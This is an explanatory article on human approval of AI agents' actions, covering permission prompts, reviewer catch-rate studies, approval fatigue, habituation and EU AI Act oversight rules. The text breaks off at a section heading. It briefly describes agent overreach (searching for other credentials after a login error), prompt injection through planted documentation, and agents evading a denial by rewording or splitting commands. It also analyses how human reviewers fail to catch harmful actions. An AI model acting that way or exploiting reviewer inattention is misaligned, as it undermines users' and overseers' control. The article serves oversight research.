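# Human escalation as a safety mechanism for AI agents: overload, bias and persuasive model output

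## What happens when an AI agent asks a person for approval?

Human escalation is a safety mechanism in which the software around an AI agent pauses before a risky step, such as deleting files, sending a message or spending money, and passes the decision to a human reviewer. The reviewer may be the user who gave the agent its task or an employee whose job is to check what agents do. Coding assistants, chatbots with access to a user's accounts and other office tools all use some version of this mechanism, and European Union law will require human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses.

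*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "AI agent" for a system that combines a large language model with other software so that it can call and execute external tools. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool (such as a command line, an email program or a payment service) and gives the details, such as the exact command to run. A separate program, the runtime, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next step. An agent takes many such steps on its own, which is why *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) did not count software that only auto-completes code as an agent.

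Escalation happens after the model writes a tool call and before the runtime executes it. The call has not yet changed anything outside the model, and the runtime can wait for a person's decision.

### One action, step by step

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and many branches exist both on a developer's own machine and on a server the whole team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches the old ones, and proposes a command to delete every match. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this case, adapted from the company's internal log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. The request is vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

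Before any person sees the command, a rule or a model decides whether to pause. Rules are simpler. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs commands or modifies files, and users can add rules that let particular kinds of command through. A rule that exempts read-only steps would let the agent list the branches but stop it before the delete. If the rules do not settle whether to pause, a second model can judge the action. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can also request human input when it needs an instruction clarified, and the program that coordinates the work can call for a review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost.

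If the agent pauses, the reviewer gets a permission prompt, a message that describes one proposed action for the reviewer to approve or reject. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes how this works in a framework for personal agents. The runtime halts at the tool call, sends the user the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a rationale, and keeps the session intact however long the reply takes. Our developer would see the delete command with its pattern, and perhaps a line explaining that these branches look stale.

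The developer then allows or denies the request. Many tools add a third choice, such as "don't ask again", which turns a single answer into a standing rule. A denial can be ambiguous. If a developer refuses a request to delete all the branches on a server that match a pattern, the refusal might mean that the pattern is too broad or that the agent should leave the server alone. An agent that receives only the refusal could go on to propose deleting the same branches one at a time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about approval requests, and they recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

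If the person approves the command, the runtime executes it and the agent continues; otherwise, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Each refusal comes with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. In the branches example, a sensible next step would be to ask the developer which ones they meant. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in a human.

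Products differ in how often they ask users for approval. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and users could not grant it in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set a permission policy for the browser. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked the user by default but also appeared to use automated review. Anthropic later announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that automated review would be the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

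### Why an agent proposes something harmful

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and the branch deletion could come from any of them.

The agent may show too much initiative. It correctly understands that the user wants a tidy repository, but does more to tidy it than the user would approve. Another agent in Anthropic's log ran into a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials it could use. Actions that go beyond what the user asked for or authorised are called overreach.

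Or the agent makes an honest mistake about how far the action reaches, for example by treating a colleague's branch as its own.

A third possibility is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in a file or on a web page can steer the agent as if the user had typed it. An instruction to AI assistants in the repository's documentation, such as "delete every release branch", might be enough to make the agent try to do it.

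Finally, the agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues an aim of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates each new model for it. Similarly, most of the permission systems in Michael and Roesner's survey that have a stated threat model are designed for agents that make mistakes or that attackers can manipulate, not for malicious agents.

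The developer sees the same command in all four cases, and denying it works equally well in each. But the problem is harder to spot when the agent has merely been overeager, because there is nothing hostile to notice and its steps look like reasonable problem-solving. A reviewer who looks only for signs of an attack will approve the deletion. It is more useful to compare the command with the request and check whether anyone asked to delete branches on the server.

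### Before, during and after the action

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human oversight" for all the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, interrupt or override an automated system, and approval before an action is only one of them. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did at least four kinds of oversight work. They set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. To set a limit beforehand, a developer with old branches to clear could withhold the agent's credentials for the server, so the dangerous command would fail even if someone approved it.

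In live supervision, a person reads the trace (the record of the agent's plan, steps, reasoning text and screenshots) as it grows and interrupts if the work goes wrong. The agent does not wait for the person, so a delete command can finish before anyone has read it. A person can instead review the trace afterwards, without time pressure, which suits work that can be undone. For example, Claude Code's auto mode skips its check for edits to files inside the project because developers can review those edits later through version control.

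Deleting a branch that nobody has copied cannot be undone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that asking a person about an irreversible action after the agent has committed it only notifies them and no longer gives them control. The final output can also hide the damage, since a tidy list of branches looks the same whether or not the missing ones held unfinished work. In practice, people mix methods of oversight. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners adjust how closely they watch an agent according to their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the likely consequences.

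### Counting good and bad decisions

The action in a permission prompt is either acceptable or not, and the reviewer either allows or denies it. The table sorts 100 prompts into these four combinations, using invented numbers.

| | Reviewer allows | Reviewer denies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorised action | 3 (missed) | 1 (caught) |
| Acceptable action | 94 (work goes ahead) | 2 (work blocked needlessly) |

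The approval rate is the share of all prompts that the reviewer allows, here 97 out of 100. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions shown to the reviewer that the reviewer stops, here one out of four, or 25%. A false alarm is an acceptable action that the system escalates or blocks. All 96 actions in the bottom row are false alarms because none needed a person's attention, and the two denials also blocked some of the user's work.

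A high approval rate is little evidence by itself of how well a reviewer catches harmful actions. If only three of the 100 actions had been harmful and the reviewer had denied just those three, the approval rate would still be 97%, but the catch rate would be 100%. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It takes the later figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That comparison is suggestive, but people have more reason to disagree with a plan for doing a job than with a routine command. Companies can read approval rates straight from their logs, but to measure the catch rate, someone has to know which actions were harmful, so researchers plant harmful actions. In Anthropic's own test of this kind, with 1,053 paid testers, the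 catch rate was 13.6%.

The catch rate also leaves out harmful actions that never reached the reviewer. If a rule escalates 80% of harmful actions and the reviewer stops half of those, only 40% of all harmful actions are stopped.

### What a useful approval needs

An approval step protects against a harmful action only if the reviewer has the relevant facts, has the time and skill to judge them, and can stop the action. These conditions draw on work by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention) and intentions that fit the role.

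The developer needs to know which branches the pattern matches, whether they are on the shared server, who else uses them, and whether anyone could restore them. An approval prompt that shows only the pattern includes none of this information.

In addition to the relevant information, a reviewer needs time, skill and attention. A complete list of branches doesn't help someone who has two seconds to look or doesn't know what a remote deletion does. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention to permission prompts after many routine ones. A reviewer in that state may not evaluate any of the facts, even when all of them are on the screen.

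The last condition is not met when the person has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that does not work. An approval prompt is also a pseudo-option if it appears after the deletion has run, or if the agent gets around a denial by rewording the command.

Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On that view, a log entry showing that the developer clicked "allow" is not enough to establish who is to blame. If the prompt hid what the command would do, the developer knew less and is therefore less responsible for the lost branches.

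Which condition is most at risk depends partly on who the reviewer is. Only users know what they meant by "clean up", but they also want the task finished. They pursue a goal through the agent while judging whether each of its steps is safe, a double role that Mitchell and colleagues single out. Sterz and colleagues treat such role conflicts as a threat to fitting intentions. Separate staff have less stake in finishing the job and may know the server's rules and the other teams that rely on it. But they don't know the user's intent unless the prompt or the trace supplies it, and an employee who reviews many agents has less time for each.

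### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal statement of what overseers need is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by use, so an agent that tidies a code repository would not ordinarily qualify. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar means. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion, or its lack of a warning, despite evidence against it.

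Much of this matches the conditions above, but the Article doesn't specify how much time a reviewer should have or how many decisions one person can take on. Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but rarely address whether anyone could do it at each decision point. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the clause on automation bias focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce.

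None of this applies yet. The duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027. It also set a start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems put on the market before their duties start must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

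## How often do reviewers stop a harmful action?

Requiring a person to be in charge of an AI system is only useful if that person stops harmful actions. Results vary widely across the studies that have measured this for AI agents. Paid testers in an Anthropic experiment stopped about one dangerous command in seven, while players of a browser game stopped roughly two in three. Much of that gap probably comes from how each study presented the danger, so the set-ups matter as much as the figures.

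### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published its experiment in August 2026, as part of a comparison between human approval and the automated review in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than in their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

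Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it. The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

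Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of all permission prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, they were hardly telling the dangerous command apart from the rest late in a session. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts, so this is a guess.

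The sample is large, and each tester met a single dangerous command among many routine ones, without warning, which is roughly how a developer would meet one at work. But several features of the experiment limit how well the 13.6% figure generalizes to real projects.

The testers were paid to complete a session in a throwaway environment and had nothing to lose, so they might have approved a deletion that they would refuse on their employer's server. This would make the catch rate too low. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they would when working alone, which would make the rate too high. The experiment cannot show which effect was larger.

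It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", while the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, calls them paid developers. The article does not list the planted commands either, so readers cannot check Anthropic's claim that the danger was clear. Most programmers would see the danger in a command that deletes a home directory, but not in one that changes where a machine looks for software updates.

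Each tester saw only one such command, so the experiment measures a rate across people, not the reliability of any one person. Everyone might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or a careful minority might catch almost all of them while everyone else catches none. In the second case, an organisation could solve much of the problem by choosing its reviewers well.

The decline over a session is harder to interpret than the overall rate. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through each session", not whether the study chose the position at random. If the swap came after a fixed number of minutes, testers who click quickly would have answered more prompts by then. They would be overrepresented in the group with 50 or more prompts, and that group would do worse even if nobody's attention had faded. Random placement would remove most of this problem. The group was also a minority.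 If no group stopped more than 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% implies that the group that stopped only 5% had at most about 300 testers. Approval fatigue is a plausible reason for the drop, but these figures don't isolate its effect.

Finally, Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The results appeared in the article that announced automated review as the new default, and they were the main argument for the change. Willison accepted that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the article's separate claims about prompt injection. It would be reasonable to want the same for the figures on human reviewers. Still, small design choices are unlikely to explain a result this low, because even if the true catch rate were twice as high, reviewers would let almost three in four dangerous commands through.

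### A browser game with 409,000 decisions

An independent developer has published results from a much larger, but less controlled, test in the form of a free browser game. Players have 60 seconds to approve or deny as many of a coding agent's commands as they can. Some commands are routine, such as running a project's tests, while others would send the player's passwords to a stranger's server. Players lose points for each mistake, and the game freezes for a couple of seconds.

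The maker's own report, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, or about ten decisions per run. Around 34% of the commands were threats, so a player typically saw three or four per run.

The report equates the "1 in 3" in its title with a mean accuracy of 66.3%, but does not say whether accuracy covers only threats or all commands. This matters because a player who approved every command would be right about 66% of the time. The report's miss rates for each type of threat show that players did much better than approving everything. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the machine. They missed 23.8% of commands that make lasting changes to a system, 33.4% of those that send data out or run untrusted code, and 35.0% of those that read files outside the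 project, such as stored cloud credentials. The catch rate over all threats is therefore between 65% and 88%, probably towards the lower end.

Players did worst when a familiar name hid the danger. The command they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of them approved. npm is a standard tool for JavaScript projects, and this command runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under "analyze". In the game, the script sent its output to an outside server. The agent's log displayed the full script just above the prompt, but most players apparently did not use this information. Players approved this command and two similar ones in 52.5% of 9,482 decisions, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of the same broad kind.

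Many players also blocked harmless work. Players refused 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, a routine step before rebuilding a program, and 59% of requests to download packages from a company's internal server. The catch rates should be read alongside these refusals, because a player can stop every threat by refusing everything. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt they saw.

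Some commands had no clear right answer. Players split almost evenly over a request to display a shell configuration file, with 45.9% approving it. Showing the file to the agent exposes any passwords the developer keeps in it, but is otherwise harmless. The game scored the command without knowing whether the player kept passwords there.

The miss rate also changed during the game, falling over the first few commands and then rising towards the end. This pattern held even when the maker compared only runs of similar length and left out players who had blocked everything. Players had little time to get tired in a one-minute game, though, and the maker suggests they may have rushed to fit in a few more commands before the clock ran out.

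The players were volunteers. Many probably read Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where the game attracted attention. The maker's first post, scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, notes that a few people sent in forged scores, including some for 465 commands reviewed in a single minute. A few forgeries would barely affect totals this large. Every player also knew the game was about spotting threats, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the results at work.

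### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of harm in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Dark patterns are page designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. The researchers built mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 dark patterns. They asked 22 people to do eight tasks alone and to supervise OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, on eight others.

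The supervisors watched a recording of Operator at work, shown beside its written plan, and could pause at any time. The study counted letting the recording run as approval and skipping the rest as disagreement. Nobody told the supervisors beforehand that the study was about dark patterns.

Supervision appeared to help. Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation in 72% of tasks when they worked alone and in about 85% when they supervised Operator. The paper's text reports improvement for 14 of the 16 patterns, but its results table shows higher avoidance for only ten, no change for four and lower avoidance for two. Only about ten or a dozen people did each task in each condition, so one person could shift a result by eight to ten percentage points.

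But 85% is not a catch rate, because Operator deserves much of the credit. In an earlier phase of the study, the researchers ran it without a supervisor. It avoided 11 of the 16 patterns unaided, and on those 11 the supervised result was always above 90%. On the other five, Operator had stopped to ask the user what to do. These five are the better test of the person's contribution:

| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising Operator |
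|---|---|---|
| Trick questions (confusing wording on a consent box) | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Bad defaults (harmful settings already selected) | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information (important details disguised as irrelevant) | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration (an optional account that looks compulsory) | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The average rate of avoiding these five patterns rises from 33% without supervision to 54% with it, but the supervised pairs still fell for the manipulation almost half the time.

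Supervisors could avoid a dark pattern without noticing it. Tang and colleagues found that they often ended a task because Operator had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Supervisors reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% for people who did the task themselves. Several said that they looked only at the product or browser tab that Operator had chosen and ignored the rest of the page.

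People can easily stop an agent on suspicion when the task is fictional and they lose nothing by skipping it. Someone who wanted the purchase to go through would have a reason to let Operator continue.

### Why the rates differ

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people without software backgrounds blocked 59.6% of overreach when asked to approve each of an agent's everyday actions separately.

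| Study | Reviewers | How often a harmful action came up | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers in coding sessions | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a 60-second game | About 34% of commands | Roughly two thirds |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 people watching recordings of an agent | One dark pattern per task | 54% on the five patterns that Operator did not avoid unaided |
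| Yan | 34 people supervising a simulated day of errands | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

The clearest difference between the game and Anthropic's experiment is how common the harmful actions were. A player who finds a threat in every third command soon learns to look for the next one. In Anthropic's experiment, a tester could answer dozens of prompts without meeting any danger, and would have seen no benefit from checking closely until the one harmful prompt appeared. Frequent threats also make people more willing to refuse any command, which raises both the catch rate and the number of false alarms. The game's players blocked many safe commands, while Claude Code users block few prompts of any kind.

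The reviewers' expectations also differed. Players of the game were told that some commands were dangerous, while Anthropic's testers believed they were in a coding study. Shell commands are also harder to judge than the plain sentences in Yan's study, which described purchases, messages and deletions. But Anthropic's testers did worst with commands that the company considered clearly dangerous, so difficulty alone cannot explain the gap.

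The four studies differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference affects the rate at which reviewers stop harmful actions. A good test would keep the commands and the people the same and vary only how often a dangerous command appears. Until someone runs it, 13.6% is the most relevant of these figures for a developer who approves routine commands all day, because harmful actions in that work are rare and come without warning. The higher rates may be closer to what a reviewer achieves on a short list of actions that another check has marked as suspicious. None of the four studies tested employees whose job is to review agents for an organisation, and they might do better or worse than any of these groups.

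### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code's 97% approval rate is weak evidence about the catch rate, and the rarer dangerous prompts are, the weaker it becomes.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer denies that one and allows the other 999, for an approval rate of 99.9%. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%, only 0.1 percentage points higher.

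Now consider two reviewers who each approve 97%, like the average Claude Code user. Both deny 30 prompts out of 1,000.

| Reviewer | Acceptable actions denied (of 999) | Dangerous action stopped? | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | Yes | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | No | 100% |
| Careful, and often disagrees with the agent | 29 | Yes | 97.0% |
| Denies some prompts but misses the danger | 30 | No | 97.0% |

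The last two reviewers look the same in a company's logs, although one would catch the dangerous command and the other would not.

Let *p* be the share of prompts that involve a dangerous action, *c* the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer denies (the catch rate), and *f* the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer denies. The approval rate is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *c*). When *p* is one in 1,000, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points, while raising *f* from zero to 3% lowers it by about three. So when dangerous actions are rare, the approval rate mostly measures how often reviewers deny acceptable ones.

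The catch rate can still greatly affect the damage. A developer who answers 100 prompts on each of 250 working days would see 25 dangerous commands a year at this invented rate. If they stopped 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, about 22 would run. If they stopped two thirds, about eight would run. The developer's approval rate would differ by about 0.05 percentage points between the two cases.

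An approval rate is more informative when harmful actions are common. If 34% of prompts were threats, as in the browser game, a reviewer who denied 3% of prompts could stop at most 9% of the threats. Anthropic has not published the share of ordinary coding prompts that are dangerous, so its 97% approval rate does not set a useful limit on the share of dangerous actions that reviewers stop.

The rise in the approval rate from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March to 97% in August is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but agents may also have proposed fewer objectionable commands, or the people who refused most often may have moved to another mode. Users approve only 61% of plans, and the gap between the two rates is somewhat better evidence that they approve permission prompts by habit.

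### Standing permissions and sessions without prompts

Many Claude Code users have reduced the number of permission prompts they see, and some see none. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter, such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data over the network, so the second kind of rule lets the agent do almost anything a shell command could do. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these percentages refer to all active users or only to those who have written a rule. Nearly half of active users had effectively given up approval for shell commands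 if the percentages refer to all of them, and about a quarter had if they refer only to those with a rule.

Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned prompts off entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

These habits make approval less protective overall. Suppose that dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and reviewers stop 13.6% of the dangerous commands in the rest. Reviewers would then stop about 10% of all dangerous commands, and standing rules would reduce that share further. Some developers, however, turn off prompts because they run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the damage by limiting which files and networks the agent can reach.

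Developers' own accounts fit these figures. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. Those who do read a prompt often check only part of it. In the same study, 31.8% said they check the file named in the prompt, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or the title. Someone who read only the command would see nothing wrong with "npm run analyze".

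There is also some evidence of real damage in sessions with manual approval. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The sample included only flagged sessions, so this is not the rate for ordinary work. The figure also does not measure how often reviewers stop harmful actions, because Anthropic does not say how many similar actions users refused or whether a person saw each harmful action before it ran.

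All these figures describe a period when manual approval was the default. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in the command line and VS Code with automated review. Future approval rates will come largely from people who chose to see prompts, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 97%.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

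People who stop approving individual steps may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.

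Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, because each prompt already gives them a chance to object. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. On this interpretation, users may lose little by replacing approval before each action with live supervision.

The numbers are compatible with that account but don't establish it. An agent that runs without prompts works for longer stretches, so there is more to interrupt even if the user watches no more closely. People who complete hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

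Most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done. In the breakdown of Anthropic's data that The Decoder reproduces, the most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or to correct it. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In other cases users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the list has no separate category for stopping a dangerous action. The data show that experienced users pay some attention to their agents, but not that they would notice a harmful command in time to stop it.

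## Why can asking more often make review worse?

Every extra permission prompt gives a reviewer another chance to stop a harmful action, but also takes time and attention away from the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" to mean that agents produce more than people can properly review, and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before any particular system fails.

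As prompts multiply, reviewers can have less time for each one, get used to the message, lose focus during a long session, and stop expecting danger because almost every prompt is harmless. Any of these could help explain why the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from other kinds of work, such as reading mammograms and answering medical alerts, and some of that work is much more like agent review than the rest.

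### How many reviewers do fifty agents need?

Suppose an organisation runs 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour, and a rule escalates 10% of the calls. Reviewers then receive 100 prompts an hour. At two minutes each, those prompts take 200 minutes to review, which would occupy 3.3 full-time reviewers with no allowance for breaks, or about 33 if every call were escalated.

Three reviewers can answer only 90 prompts an hour, so the queue would grow by ten an hour and reach 80 by the end of an eight-hour day. Four reviewers can keep up on average, but agents would still wait, because prompts arrive unevenly and reviewers' idle time in quiet periods cannot be used later. The table shows the average wait when four reviewers share one queue. It uses a standard formula from queueing theory, Erlang C, which assumes that prompts arrive at random and that review times vary widely around the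 two-minute average.

| Prompts per hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 80 | 67% | 34 seconds |
| 100 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 11 minutes |
| 118 | 98% | 29 minutes |

Going from 60 to 100 prompts an hour adds less than two minutes to the wait, while going from 100 to 118 adds 27 minutes. The formula also assumes that agents keep sending prompts at the same rate while they wait. Real agents stop sending prompts until they get an answer, which would keep the queue shorter but slow the work. A fifth reviewer would cut the wait at 100 prompts an hour from two minutes to about 24 seconds, so an organisation that wants quick, careful answers has to pay reviewers for some idle time.

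A developer who approves their own agent's steps is the only reviewer. They have no queue to manage, but the agent stops until they answer, which gives them a reason to answer fast.

### Less time for each decision

Reviewers who fall behind can catch up by hurrying. Four people who receive 150 prompts an hour have 96 seconds for each prompt. If the organisation escalated all 1,000 calls, they would have about 14 seconds. That might be enough to read a command, but not to find out which branches it would delete and who else uses them.

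The harm done by haste is hard to measure. In 2013 Google's Chrome browser recorded how long people spent on warnings about a website's security certificate, the file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Of the people who ignored the warning, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds. The quicker decisions might have been worse, but people who had already decided to visit the site would also click quickly.

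Some people can speed up without missing more. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found that specialists spent an average of 74 seconds on the first woman's mammograms in a session and 55 seconds on the 200th, yet detected cancer at the same rate. These specialists set their own pace and can often tell at a glance whether an image needs a closer look. A developer who knows a project well may similarly need only a moment to review the tenth test run of the day.

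To isolate the effect of haste, an experimenter has to assign the time limit instead of letting people choose it. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, 2021) randomly gave people either five or ten seconds for each simulated X-ray image and tracked how much of the image they uncovered before deciding. The same design would work for permission prompts, with the experimenter recording which details people open.

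### Getting used to the message

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person has encountered many times, and it can happen without a decision to pay less attention. In one laboratory experiment, 15 people rated pictures of computer security warnings in a brain scanner for half an hour a day while a camera tracked their eyes. Each time a warning reappeared, they looked at fewer points on it. Their attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over five days.

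In a longer experiment, 102 students spent 15 weekdays installing Android apps on their own phones from a store that researchers had built and presented as independent. Their instructions were to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time, and they took a quiz to check that they knew which four. Although they saw fewer than five permission requests a day, the share of forbidden apps they rejected fell from 87% to 64% over the three weeks.

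Much of the decline must have come from the unchanging look of the message. The researchers had randomly assigned about half of the students to see requests whose appearance kept changing, and that group's rejection rate fell only to 76%, compared with 55% for students who always saw the same design. Boredom, or noticing that the apps did no harm, would not explain the difference, because both groups had equal reason for either.

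This is probably the closest evidence from outside AI to a user approving an agent's steps. The students were using their own devices, they wanted the app, and each request described what the software would be able to do. Their task was, if anything, easier, because more than a third of the requests were forbidden and they had a short list of what to refuse. A developer may answer 100 prompts in a day without such a list.

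Browser warnings are a looser match, because they appear only when something looks wrong. In 2013, Chrome users ignored 82% of warnings about the most common certificate problem, an issuer that the browser did not recognise. They ignored 57% of warnings about expired certificates, which were about a third as frequent. They also clicked through the more common warning faster. Habituation would produce this pattern, but the common problem may also have been harmless more often. Chrome users ignored only 23% of warnings about malicious software, and Firefox users ignored 7%, so people can take a warning seriously when it is rare and looks distinctive.

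*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded at work to about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. A typical reminder told the clinician that a patient was due for a vaccine or a test. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 16% of them, while the rest accepted 27%. After adjustment for other factors, the chance of acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

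In these figures, the number of alerts per visit and the share of repeats appear to matter more than clinicians' total workload. Clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders about as often as those who saw fewer. Six newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over the following months either. However, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% in 36 weeks. If the same holds for people reviewing agents' requests, removing duplicate prompts would be a better first step than shortening reviewers' shifts.

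Clinicians with sicker patients receive more reminders and have more urgent things to do, which could explain part of the pattern. The study also measured how often clinicians accepted alerts, not whether they were right to. A clinician may have a good reason to dismiss a third reminder about the same flu vaccine, so acceptance rates don't show how often a reviewer would make the mistake of allowing a destructive command.

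Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning study in which getting used to ordinary notifications weakened people's response to security warnings, even though people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different response. If an agent uses the same box to announce a finished task and to request a deletion, the announcements may therefore make its reviewer less attentive to the requests.

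### Attention over a long session

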